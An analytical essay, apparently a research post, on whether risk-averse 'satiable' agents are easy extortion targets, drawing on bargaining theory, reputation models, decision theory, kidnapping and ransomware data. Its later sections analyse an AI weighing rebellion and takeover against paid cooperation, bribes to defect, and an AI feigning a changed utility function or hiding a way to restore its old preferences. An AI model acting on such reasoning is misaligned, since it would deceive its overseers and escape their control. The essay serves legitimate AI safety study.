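None of these experiments involved extortion, and people may react differently to a threat than to a hard bargain. In Dickinson's take-it-or-leave-it game, the average responder would get nothing rather than accept about $6 of the $20. Miettinen and colleagues (2019) suggest that if people experience being worse off than the other side as a loss, those at a disadvantage may escalate more as conflict gets riskier, the opposite of what risk aversion implies. Targets of extortion are usually at a disadvantage.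 An artificial agent might not resent being worse off, in which case the theory based on risk aversion would fit it better than it fits people.

### Whether the threatener can commit

In ordinary bargaining, neither side has to do anything for talks to fail. If a buyer and seller can't agree on the price of a house, the sale doesn't happen. In extortion, a threatener who is refused has to act to cause the harm, usually at a loss to herself, even though the refusal has removed her reason for doing so. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's 1953 model, because threats there are binding.

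Most of the section's numbers depend on that assumption. If Alice would in fact do nothing after a refusal, Bob can keep everything he has by refusing. Any payment would leave him worse off, so Nash's solution is no payment, whatever the shape of his utility curve. The assumption is hardest to defend for the $1,909 figure, because a threatener who would have to give up $1,909 to destroy $300 would need some extraordinary way of committing herself before anybody believed her.

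A threatener doesn't need complete commitment, though, and a satiable target's caution does the most harm when commitment is partial. Suppose Alice can bind herself only to a 1% chance of pressing the button. Linear Bob would then bargain her down to $47.50. The CARA agent with $10,000 would pay $9,087, which is 95% of what it would pay if she were certain to press it. If she threatened to destroy only $300, the same 1% chance would get her $1.43 from Bob and $8.85 from the CARA agent, a trivial difference in dollars. The 1981 theorem therefore applies to extortion best when the threat is near-total loss, where slight credibility is enough, and worst when the threat is limited and the threatener would clearly rather not carry it out.

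Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. But many extortionists meet their victims only once, and no court will enforce a contract to extort.

### Whether worse terms are a loss

A defender of satiable agents can reply that an agent which gains little from a better deal loses little from a worse one. This is correct in ordinary bargaining, and in both of the examples here the CARA agent gets a larger share of its maximum utility than the linear party does. When they divide $100, the CARA agent's $44 gives it 57% of the utility it would get from the whole sum, and the linear party's $56 gives it 56%. When they divide $10,000, the CARA agent gets only $457, but this gives it 99% of its maximum utility, while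 the linear party's $9,543 gives it 95%.

Judged by its own preferences, the satiable target also gets the better deal under a threat. The CARA agent loses about 1% of its utility by paying Alice $9,538, while Bob, whose utility is linear, loses 47.5% of his by paying $4,750. When only $300 is at stake, the CARA agent pays $189 and loses 29% as much utility as it would have if the threat were carried out, while the linear target pays $142.50 and loses 47.5% as much. The satiable target is still a victim, since it would have preferred not to meet Alice at all, and under the larger threat it hands her about twice as much money as Bob does.

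The reply fails when the agent bargains for somebody else. Suppose a client hires the CARA agent to negotiate its share of $10,000 against a linear opponent, on a 10% commission. A linear negotiator would get $5,000. The CARA agent would settle for $2,177, because its $218 commission gives it 89% of the most utility it could ever get from money. The agent would have little reason to regret the result, but the client would receive over $2,500 less after commission than with a linear negotiator.

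## Whether paying once brings more threats

According to the argument that satiable agents are easy victims, they will pay often and threateners will seek them out. A single threat is not enough to test this prediction. When threats can follow one another, a target that pays loses the money plus whatever it loses through the further threats that its payment attracts. For an agent that hardly notices the money, the second loss can be much larger than the first.

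Baumann calls this a signalling effect. In *Factors of extortion scenarios* he considers it the strongest such effect on the target, and thinks it may explain why so many people feel they should never give in. It also distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining, because paying attracts more people prepared to do harm, whereas accepting a poor price attracts more people who want to trade. Carrying out a threat sends signals too. It makes the next threat more believable and may earn respect within a mafia, but it also drives away anyone who might have cooperated. Baumann expects these effects to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he says this is far from clear.

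### When a threat is profitable

The condition for a profitable threat follows from Baumann's ratio r₁ in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. If a target concedes with probability x, the demand is worth d to the threatener, and each refusal costs the threatener k on average, then r₁ is d / k and threatening is profitable when

x > k / (d + k)

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) applies the same idea to ransomware. It argues that attackers will lose their incentive only if victims become less likely to pay, and that for this to happen, restoring the data must be meaningfully cheaper than paying the ransom.

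If Alice loses $500 by pressing her button and presses it after one refusal in twenty, k is $25. A $100 demand is then profitable if more than 20% of her targets concede, and a $500 demand if more than 4.8% do. Only satiable targets would pay $500. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 and $800 would pay up to $501 to escape a 5% chance of losing everything, while a linear agent with $800 would pay at most $40. So if Alice can't tell the two apart and 5% of the population are satiable agents of this kind, she can profitably demand $500 from everyone. The linear agents will refuse, and some will be ruined because their neighbours' payments make the threats profitable.

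Linear agents wouldn't be safe either, because Alice could demand $40 from each of them, and threats that cost nothing to make will go to everybody. But if Alice must spend $100 to find a victim and set up the threat, she loses money on a linear agent and makes about $400 from the satiable one. Satiable agents should therefore attract more of the threats that take effort, provided that threateners can recognise which agents are satiable.

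For some threateners k is negative, because refusal leaves them better off than if they had never made the threat. In Perdikakis's model of ransomware, an attacker whose victim refuses can still sell the stolen data. If the data sells for more than the attack cost, the attack is profitable even if nobody pays a ransom, so refusing to pay won't prevent it.

### Five payments and a refusal

Suppose a threatener demands $100 from the CARA agent with $800, and the agent has a 5% chance of losing everything if it refuses. After each payment, the threatener repeats the demand and the threat. The agent judges each demand as if it were the last.

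| Wealth when the demand arrives | Critical risk | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $800 | 0.06% | Pays |
| $700 | 0.16% | Pays |
| $600 | 0.43% | Pays |
| $500 | 1.2% | Pays |
| $400 | 3.2% | Pays |
| $300 | 9.0% | Refuses |

When the agent refuses the sixth demand, it has a 95% chance of keeping $300, for an expected utility of about 0.90. If it had refused the first demand and no others had followed, it would have had a 95% chance of keeping $800, for an expected utility of about 0.95. The five payments gained it nothing, because it still ended up taking the same 5% risk.

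Paying would have been right if the threatener had stopped at five demands. The agent would then have $300 for certain, which has a utility of 0.9502, compared with 0.9497 for refusing at the start. If six or more demands are coming, the agent does best to refuse the first. The limit is five because the agent would pay at most $501 to be rid of the danger for good. Because it judges each demand alone, it pays nearly that much and is still in danger.

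An agent rarely knows how many demands to expect, but it can plan to pay now and refuse if the threatener comes back. With $800, this is better than refusing at once if the payment has more than a 1.1% chance of ending the demands. The required chance rises to 3% at $700, 8% at $600, 22% at $500 and 63% at $400. An agent that starts with $800 and thinks each payment has a 10% chance of ending the demands should therefore pay three times and then refuse. If it becomes less confident each time the threatener returns, it should refuse sooner. Foresight thus undermines the case for paying repeatedly, but a satiable agent still has reason to pay the first demand, since doing so leaves it almost as well off as before.

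The same calculation applies if the next demand comes from a stranger who has heard about the payment. The agent should pay the first $100 unless it is about 99% sure that paying will bring another threat just as dangerous. It should refuse if paying is certain to bring two such threats. Baumann makes the related point that when many threateners compete for one victim, giving in to all of them may be impossible, which makes a general refusal to pay more attractive.

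Linear agents can be short-sighted too. The next table shows the total each agent would hand over if it judged every demand separately, with the same 5% risk each time.

| Size of each demand | CARA agent pays in total | Linear agent pays in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $500 | Nothing |
| $20 | $640 | $400 |
| $1 | $782 | $780 |

A patient threatener who demands $1 at a time could take nearly everything from either agent. Giving in this way is a worse mistake for the linear agent by its own standards, because it would pay only $40 to remove the danger altogether. But small demands are profitable only if targets rarely refuse. With k at $25, targets would have to concede to a $1 demand more than 96% of the time.

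So far, refusing has ended the threats. Suppose instead that the agent will face ten demands whatever it does, and that each refusal carries a 5% risk. Its best plan is to pay five and refuse five, in any order, which gives an expected utility of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for refusing all ten. The case for refusing early therefore depends on whether a refusal discourages later threats.

### The chain-store paradox

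The best-known analysis of this question concerns a chain store with branches in many towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing store. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war costs more than sharing, but fighting in the first few towns might deter rivals in the rest.

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (reprinted in 1988), the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone is fully rational and fully informed. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market. The last rival knows this and opens a store whatever happened before. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain shares there too, and the same logic applies to every earlier town. Selten found the strategy of frightening rivals more convincing than the proof, so he called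 the result a paradox. The story applies to threats if opening a store stands for making a threat, sharing the market for conceding, and a price war for refusing and taking the consequences.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the common-sense answer holds if rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is a "strong" type that prefers price wars to sharing the market. Strong chains always fight, so sharing once proves that the chain is weak, and every later rival will open a store. A weak chain therefore fights early on to hide its weakness.

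The break-even condition applies directly to their model. A rival gains b if the chain shares and loses 1 − b if it fights, so opening a store is worthwhile when the chance of sharing is above 1 − b. Suppose b = ½, so that a threatener would lose as much from a refusal as they would gain from a payment, and the target has a 10% chance of being strong. With four or more threats still possible, nobody makes one. With three left, a weak target would refuse only one time in three. The threatener then expects a concession 60% of the time, more than the 50% needed, and so makes the threat. If the target refuses, the chance that it is strong rises from 10% to 25%.

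Even less doubt deters threats if the series is longer. With a one-in-1,000 chance that the target is strong, threateners make no threats while more than ten opportunities remain. When a refusal costs the threatener less, deterrence requires more remaining opportunities. For Alice's $100 demand, with k at $25, b is 0.8 and the same doubt deters threats only when at least 31 opportunities remain.

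Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt among rivals. In their model the chain always loses money by fighting, but rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a greater sacrifice, when its owner will be able to use it more often.

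If a company publishes its AI's preferences, threateners may know exactly how much the AI loses by refusing. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a reputation can survive even then, as long as each threatener is unsure what the others know. Selten's argument requires everyone to know the target's preferences, to know that everyone knows them, and so on. A public document could come close to meeting that condition, though it would still leave doubt about whether the AI has the preferences described.

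A threatener who keeps returning also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson studied what happens when each side is unsure whether the other is strong. The result resembles a game of chicken, in which both sides may take losses for some time, each hoping the other will give in first.

### Whether a satiable agent would bother

An agent with a reputation for refusing threats avoids future payments. A satiated agent hardly minds making those payments, so it seems to have little reason to build such a reputation.

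In Kreps and Wilson's model, the strength of the motive is a number a, which is what the target gains when a threatener stays away, divided by what it loses by refusing a threat instead of conceding. If c is the target's critical risk and q the chance of punishment after a refusal,

a = c / (q − c)

and it takes about 1/a deterred threats to make up for one refusal. This applies when q is above c, since otherwise the target would refuse for its own immediate benefit. For a demand of $100 from an agent with $800 and a 20% chance of total loss, a is 1.67 for the linear agent, so deterring a single threat is enough. For the CARA agent a is about 0.003, so it would have to deter about 346. At a 5% chance of total loss the CARA agent would need to deter 86, while the linear agent would refuse anyway.

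Impatience widens the gap between the linear and CARA agents. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak target concedes to the first threat if it gives each encounter less than 1 / (1 + a) of the weight of the one before. At the 20% risk, the linear agent would concede only if it discounted each later encounter by more than 62%, while the CARA agent would concede with a discount of as little as 0.3%.

The gap is much smaller for modest threats. If the threatener is certain to destroy $300 after a refusal, the CARA agent has to deter about ten later threats and the linear agent two. The CARA agent's figure doesn't depend on its wealth.

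These results seem to conflict with the series of $100 demands, where six were enough to make early refusal the best choice. They differ because Kreps and Wilson add up the payoffs from separate encounters, which fits an agent that starts each one with $800 again. In the series, every payment came out of the same $800, and the fifth reduced the agent's utility by about 55 times as much as the first. If an agent's income replaces the $100 between demands, each payment reduces its utility only slightly, so it has little reason to build a reputation. An agent has good reason to refuse early when its reserve is running down, even though the first payment would reduce its utility by almost nothing.

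If losing everything in one encounter also meant having nothing in all later ones, building a reputation for refusing would be a bad idea for an agent with a steady income, because it would risk 5% of all its future utility to save 0.06%. So the claim that satiable agents pay often is most convincing for agents with a secure income who face occasional grave threats. Each payment is then sensible even if the agent foresees the later threats, and threateners have good reason to return.

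### Governments and kidnappers

A rich government is in a similar position when kidnappers hold one of its citizens. In Baumann's example, kidnappers demand $1 million from the United States, which could easily afford it and values the citizen's life at much more. He still thinks it unclear whether paying would be better, because it would encourage other groups to take hostages and strengthen the group that received the money. According to Baumann, the major Western powers all signed a commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain have kept it.

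In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They sorted countries into three groups by how often the countries made concessions. They then estimated when the average rate of kidnappings changed, using a statistical model that treats the number in each period as varying randomly around that rate. Depending on the group, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

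If the larger estimates are right, 39% to 47% of the kidnappings in 2001–2013 would not have happened without the concessions. The number of extra kidnappings each concession caused depends on how many concessions were made. If every kidnapping ended in a concession, each concession caused less than half an extra kidnapping on average, but if only a third did, each caused more than one. For the CARA agent in the earlier example, a first payment would be worth making at roughly the lower rate but not at roughly the higher one.

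The main difficulty is that nobody assigned policies to countries at random. Kidnappers who win concessions may be better organised than others, and might have taken more hostages anyway. Countries that pay also differ from those that refuse in where their citizens travel and what else their governments do about terrorism. Following the same countries over time accounts for some of these differences, but not for changes in the kidnappers.

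Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the early 1970s, doubts that refusal deters much. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) recalls finding little correlation in his early case studies between a government's negotiating policy and whether more kidnappings followed. He says kidnappers may not know the policy, or may not believe it, since American families and companies often pay ransoms and the government itself once secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages. They may also not care, because holding Americans brings publicity or protection from attack even if nobody pays, which means k is negative for them in the break-even condition.

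According to RAND's summary of the paper, more recent research also casts doubt on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers, although one study found that American ransom payments would have prompted more kidnappings. Both findings could be right, because concessions could encourage kidnappers who want money even if a declared policy of refusal does little to discourage those who want something else.

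Jenkins concludes that kidnappings depend most on what happens to the kidnappers, and that they decline where the authorities catch kidnappers and destroy their groups. This would make threats riskier for the threatener whatever the target does. But Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings in their data, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

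Refusing to pay can also harm hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages in its database came after a failed rescue in 2010, when France resolved to make fewer payments. It attributes the increase in deaths to the change of policy. The evidence for this is weak, because a count of deaths doesn't show how many hostages were at risk before and after, and the rescue raids may have been as dangerous as the refusals. Still, a government that refuses to pay in order to protect future hostages puts current ones at risk, while the agent with $800 would bear the risk itself.

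### Victims with and without insurance

Ransomware is a closer comparison than kidnapping, and there are more cases to study. A firm whose insurer covers ransoms loses little by paying, much as a satiable agent loses little by conceding. If victims who lose less by paying do so more often, insured firms should pay more often than uninsured ones. If frequent payment attracts threats, criminals should also attack insured firms more often.

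In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined Dutch police reports from 2019 to 2022 with the records of a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Of the 430 victims in their main comparison, 28% paid, including 44% of those with insurance and 24% of those without. This difference looks like strong support for the first argument.

The gap disappeared in an analysis of 382 attacks that accounted for other differences between the victims. Insurance had no detectable effect on whether a victim paid (p = 0.61), but among victims who paid, the insured paid about 2.7 times as much. Working backups made the clearest difference to whether victims paid. Of those who could fully recover their data, 11% paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups.

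This fits the earlier finding that a satiable agent would meet much larger demands, but it is weak evidence that cheap payment doesn't also lead to frequent payment. Only 75 of the victims whose response was known had insurance, and the estimate is consistent with their odds of paying being anywhere from about a third to nearly twice those of uninsured victims. The analysis also compared victims who had used the response company with victims who hadn't. Insurers often hire such companies, and victims who used one paid far more often. If insurance makes victims more likely to pay partly because insurers bring in the response company, the analysis would have removed some of insurance's effect on payment.

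The 65 professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* also disagreed about whether insurance makes victims more likely to pay. In the paper's model, insurance can encourage payment in some ways and discourage it in others. RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) quotes a report's conclusion that insurance isn't fuelling ransomware by encouraging payment, but isn't making victims more restrained either.

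A survey showing that insured firms are more likely to have been attacked does not establish that criminals seek them out. In a survey for the security company Barracuda, reported by CSO, 77% of organisations with cyber insurance had suffered at least one successful attack, against 65% of those without. Insured organisations were also 70% more likely to have suffered several. Barracuda's chief technology officer took this to mean that attackers target the insured. But firms also have good reason to buy insurance if they have just been attacked or know they are attractive targets. Either would produce the same figures even if attackers ignored insurance.

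The best available answer to this problem is *MythBusters* (2026), a study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen. It used more than ten years of records on clients with revenue below $1 billion. The researchers grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends before any of them bought cyber insurance, then compared buyers with non-buyers before and after the purchase, accounting for size, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance raised the risk of a ransomware attack.

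Marsh sells insurance and has an interest in this result. Its study failed to detect an increase in ransomware risk, which is not enough to conclude that insurance "does not increase ransomware risk." Insured firms might be more tempting to attackers but also harder to break into, and these effects could cancel out. The report quoted by RUSI found growing evidence that insurers are raising security standards. Even so, the study is much better evidence than Barracuda's survey, because it looks at what changed when firms bought cover.

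Attackers may not know who has insurance when they choose their victims. Perdikakis describes evidence that the more sophisticated groups search for insurance policies after breaking in, to decide how much to demand. That would explain why insured victims pay more without suffering more attacks. A satiable agent whose preferences were public would lose this protection.

Recent figures from insurers show that fewer or smaller payments don't quickly bring fewer attacks. The insurer Coalition reported that 86% of attacked companies paid nothing, while the average initial demand rose 47% in 2025 to more than £1 million (Insurance Times, *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware*, 2026). The insurance provider Cowbell saw 45% more ransomware attacks last year, although average payments had fallen by about 44% between 2022 and 2025 (Claims Journal, 2026). Each insurer's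 figures cover its own customers, and an insurer that gains customers will see more attacks even if the risk to each customer stays the same.

Attacks could continue because they may be profitable even if most victims refuse to pay. If 14% of victims paid a full £1 million, attackers would profit on average as long as each refusal cost them less than about £163,000. Victims who pay usually bargain the sum down, so the real limit is lower, but it may still be far above what a failed attack costs.

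Like a satiable agent, an insured firm doesn't mind the ransom, but the insurer that pays it does. An insurer handles many attacks, so unlike a single victim, it has a motive to build a reputation for refusing to pay. It can also decline to cover ransoms at all, as AXA did for new policies in France in 2021. A satiable agent that pays from its own surplus has no insurer to restrain it and, unless it finds a guarantor, nobody to cover its losses if it refuses.

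## Whether a policy of refusal makes satiability irrelevant

A reputation for refusing threats helps only a target that expects more of them. But some decision theorists think a rational agent should refuse even a single threat that nobody else will ever hear about, provided the threatener made it only because she expected the agent to give in. If they are right, a satiable agent need not concede more readily than any other agent, however little it would lose by conceding.

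### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts payment. The victim then gets a letter saying the program is running.

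An agent following causal decision theory compares the effects of its available actions. Since the program is already running, the agent can either pay $1,000 or lose $1 million, so it pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this. An agent following functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that procedure, so if the procedure led to refusal, she would almost certainly never have run the program. The agent therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer can predict this, it receives no letter.

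In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein reach a similar result by having the agent choose a whole policy, a rule for responding to anything it might observe. Such theories are called "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before taking account of what it has observed. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 is based on this idea. Even a causal agent would pay to bind itself to refuse if it knew in advance that blackmail was coming. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for an agent to bind itself, it is also rational to act as though it had, without the trouble and expense.

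A flawed way of deciding can also make an agent easy to exploit, whatever its preferences. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news. Suppose an honest predictor writes to a homeowner that exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or it has termites that will cost $1 million and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying would mean the house has no termites. Agents that follow causal or functional decision theory refuse, because paying can't affect whether there are termites.

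### Conceding less than a third of the time

A target can deter threats without refusing every one. It can concede at random, just rarely enough that threatening it loses money on average.

The same method works in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 is fair but the first offers only $4. If the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first player, who keeps $6 when the offer is accepted, averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better by offering an even split. The second player still gets $4 most of the time.

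Suppose a threatener demands $100 and each refusal costs her $50. By the break-even condition from the previous section, she loses money on average if the target concedes less than 50/150, or one third, of the time. If the target concedes 33% of the time, she loses an average of 50 cents per threat. With the same $50 cost, she would still lose money on average if the target conceded to a $10 demand up to 83% of the time, or to a $500 demand up to 9% of the time.

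This limit doesn't depend on the target's utility function. To deter Alice from making the $100 demand, linear Bob, a CARA agent and the owner of the boat money would all have to concede less than a third of the time. This differs most from deciding case by case when threats are weak. A CARA agent with $10,000 that judged each case separately would pay Alice $9,500 every time to escape a 1% risk of ruin. But a refusal would cost Alice only $5 on average, so to deter her, the agent could pay at most about once in 1,900 threats.

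The target does need to know the threatener's payoffs. If a refusal really costs her $20, the limit for the $100 demand is 17%, and a target that concedes 33% of the time gives her a profit of about $20 per threat. A target that doesn't know what a refusal would cost her is safest never conceding. If a refusal costs her nothing, no policy of occasional concession will deter her. A bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage does so for its own benefit, so an owner who refuses to pay as a matter of policy will lose the house.

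### Threats that arrive anyway

The argument for refusal is simplest when it prevents every threat. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Her program can't be stopped except by payment, so each such mistake ends in disaster for both of them. If she makes it 0.09% of the time, a victim that always refuses loses $900 on average, while one that always pays loses $1,000. The functional agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in its hand. If she makes the mistake more than 0.1% of the time, the functional agent pays. (The paper's example of such a rate, 0.011%, must be a slip for 0.11%.)

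The 0.1% is $1,000 divided by $1 million, which is the victim's critical risk. So the target's utility function matters again as soon as deterrence can fail. Let ε be the chance that a refuser receives the threat anyway, and q the chance of punishment after a refusal. If a target that always paid would certainly receive the threat, a policy of always refusing is better when

ε < critical risk / q

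For a $100 demand on an agent with $800, the highest tolerable values of ε are as follows.

| Threat | Linear agent | CARA agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain loss of everything | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| 20% chance of losing everything | 62.5% | 0.29% |
| Certain loss of $300 | 33% | 9% |

The linear agent should refuse if its policy prevents most threats. Facing certain ruin, the CARA agent should refuse only if its policy prevents all but one threat in 1,700. At a 20% risk of ruin, it can tolerate one in 347, which agrees with the earlier result that a refusal is worthwhile only if it deters about 346 other threats. Conceding a third of the time helps only a little. Under certain ruin, it raises the share of threats the CARA agent can tolerate from 0.06% to 0.09%.

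A satiable agent facing total loss has the weakest reason to adopt a refusal policy, because it would risk nearly everything it values to save a payment it would hardly notice. The policy is much easier to justify against threats to only part of its wealth.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to refusing in a case much like this one. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz calls it "insane" not to pay, since the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

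The error calculation narrows this disagreement to blackmailers who predict almost perfectly. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a functional agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment less than once in a million times. It pays the dollar if the blackmailer errs once in 100,000 times. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. People who are already being blackmailed do better if they pay, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face less blackmail.

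Schwarz also questions whether the theory is well defined, because it requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving an answer that it mathematically doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

### Threateners who don't look

Refusal deters only threateners who take the target's policy into account. A threatener who can't tell refusers from payers will threaten both, and a refuser is then punished without having deterred the threat. In that case a functional agent has the same reason to pay as a causal one. An exception is when many agents share one decision procedure, because the threatener can then learn from some of them how the rest will respond. This may be common among AI systems because programs, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, are easier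 to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

A threatener may also make the kind of irrevocable commitment that Ellsberg described before she learns the target's policy, and this can work against a refuser too. Each side wants to ignore what the other has committed to, so that the other has no reason to commit. If neither yields, she makes the threat, the target refuses, and she carries it out.

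In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious winner. The target's refusal might make the threatener give up, or the threatener might commit first and make the target give in. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage, because the worse predictor can commit and rely on the other to notice.

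A defender of refusal can reply that the target should treat a committed threatener like any other. If the target concedes to the $100 demand slightly less than a third of the time, she loses money on average however early she committed, so a threatener who thought ahead wouldn't have committed. But this assumes that she chooses her policy in response to the target's, and she has the same incentive as the target to choose without first learning the other's policy. Committing this way is profitable for her if she expects the target to pay more than a third of the time. A satiable target is at a disadvantage because a threatener who knows its preferences knows that it has little reason to risk refusing.

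Suppose 1% of threateners are committed to demanding $100 and ruining anyone who refuses, whatever the target's policy, and the rest threaten only targets that pay. A linear agent with $800 loses $8 on average by refusing and $100 by paying, so it refuses. The CARA agent loses 0.01 units of utility on average by refusing and 0.0006 by paying, so it pays, and every threatener then has a reason to threaten it. It can't avoid this by paying only the committed threateners, because the others would then commit themselves too.

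An updateless agent isn't clearly safe either. Baumann notes that it might ignore any evidence that a threat is credible, which would give threateners less reason to produce such evidence. But the agent chooses its policy using its initial beliefs, which could be wrong. If the CARA agent believed that one threatener in 10,000 was committed, it would choose to refuse. If the true figure were one in 100, it would lose about 17 times as much on average by refusing as by paying. The linear agent could make the same mistake and still be right to refuse, since both figures are far below its limit of 12.5%.

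There are also reasons to expect fewer threats. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might never extort anyone, even when it could profit, because from its starting point it was as likely to be the target as the threatener. A threatener who follows causal decision theory might be unable to commit to a costly punishment, in which case targets could ignore her. Neither possibility guarantees a failure rate close to the one in 1,700 that the CARA agent needs when threatened with certain ruin.

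### Making payment costly in itself

An agent that strongly enough dislikes giving in to threats will refuse them without needing a new decision theory. Schwarz prefers this approach and points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory and has a vengeful streak would rarely face blackmail. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström propose that AI have a public aversion to giving in, which would work the same way.

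If refusing the $100 demand means certain ruin, the CARA agent with $800 will refuse only if the penalty for paying is at least about 0.999 units, nearly as much as all the money in the world is worth to it. The linear agent would need a penalty equivalent to losing $700.

An AI would make such a change only if it expected to do better by the preferences it has now. The CARA agent therefore faces the same calculation as before, and the penalty is worth adopting only if it deters all but about 0.06% of the threats. Potential threateners must also believe that the AI has changed, and they have good reason to be suspicious. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström point out that an AI would do better still by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't, or by hiding a mechanism that later restored its old preferences.

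The penalty might also block useful payments, such as bribes to potential allies, because blackmail is hard to define. In the paper's example, two players must divide $100 or get nothing. A player who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 seems reasonable. So does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

Such errors could be especially harmful to a satiable agent. Suppose a rival with a genuine legal claim has an even chance of winning everything the CARA agent owns, but would settle for $100. The agent would normally settle, but if its penalty is 1 unit and mistakenly covers settlements, it will go to court and take a 50% chance of losing everything. No payment could gain this agent more than 1 unit, so it would never make one that the penalty covered. A linear agent with a $700 penalty would still make a payment that gained it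 $1,000.

Surrogate goals avoid some of these problems by reducing the harm when refusal fails. Suppose the $800 belongs to a principal with CARA preferences, and nine in ten of the threats that get past a refusal policy are aimed at the agent's surrogate goal. The principal then suffers a tenth of the harm, so refusing is worthwhile if up to about 0.6% of threats still arrive, compared with 0.06% without the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, unlike a commitment never to give in, surrogate goals don't make the threatener worse off. She therefore has less reason to resist them by committing first. But if she ignores the surrogate goal and threatens the principal's money directly, the refusal policy exposes the principal to the full loss.

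## The dispute over risk-averse AI

The most direct argument about satiable agents and threats is over *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026. It proposes deliberately making AI systems risk-averse. Wei Dai objected online that an adversary could use threats to turn such an AI against its developers. Elliott Thornley, a co-author, replied that the AI would probably resist, because its developers could give it stronger reasons to stay loyal than an adversary could give it to defect.

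### Paying an AI not to rebel

In the paper's scenario, an AI has goals that its developers didn't intend, and it might try to escape their control and take over the universe. The developers pay the AI as long as it cooperates, and it can spend the money on its own goals. If it rebels and fails, it gets nothing.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that the developers have only a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay. If its utility were linear, it would cooperate only for more than 98% of the universe. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, owning the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. A payment of x dollars is enough if

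0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true once x is above about $393 (the paper gives about $394). If the AI thought payment 90% likely, $81 would be enough. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

The proposal doesn't require this exact level of risk aversion. An AI with α = 0.000001 would want $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be less than its work was worth. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI with α = 0.1 would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

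The paper recommends CARA partly because the AI wouldn't become bolder as it got richer. CARA is also easy to train for, because trainers can tell which gamble the AI should choose without knowing how rich it thinks it is. One suggested method is to offer the AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and reinforce the choice that the target utility function favours. The proposal doesn't work for an AI that is almost certain it could take over. The hope is that less powerful AIs would help align such an AI before it arrived.

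### Larger offers from outsiders

*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an outsider trying to buy an AI's loyalty can't make up for low credibility with a larger offer. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will pay, it will stay with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

According to the paper, the AI would probably trust its developers more because they would have made public commitments and built up a record of paying. The outsider's offer might also be a test. But if the AI did trust an outsider more, the developers couldn't win it back by offering more money either. An outsider with a 52% chance of paying would need to offer only about $326 to beat the developers' $394.

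A secret bribe is a little different because the AI might also keep its salary. Thornley points out that a CARA agent holding $500 is 99.3% of the way to its maximum utility, so it won't accept a 0.7% chance of losing that money, however large the bonus. It would therefore turn down every bribe if the developers had at least a 0.7% chance of finding out and taking everything. A linear AI with $500 would accept a 1% chance of discovery for a bribe of just over $5.

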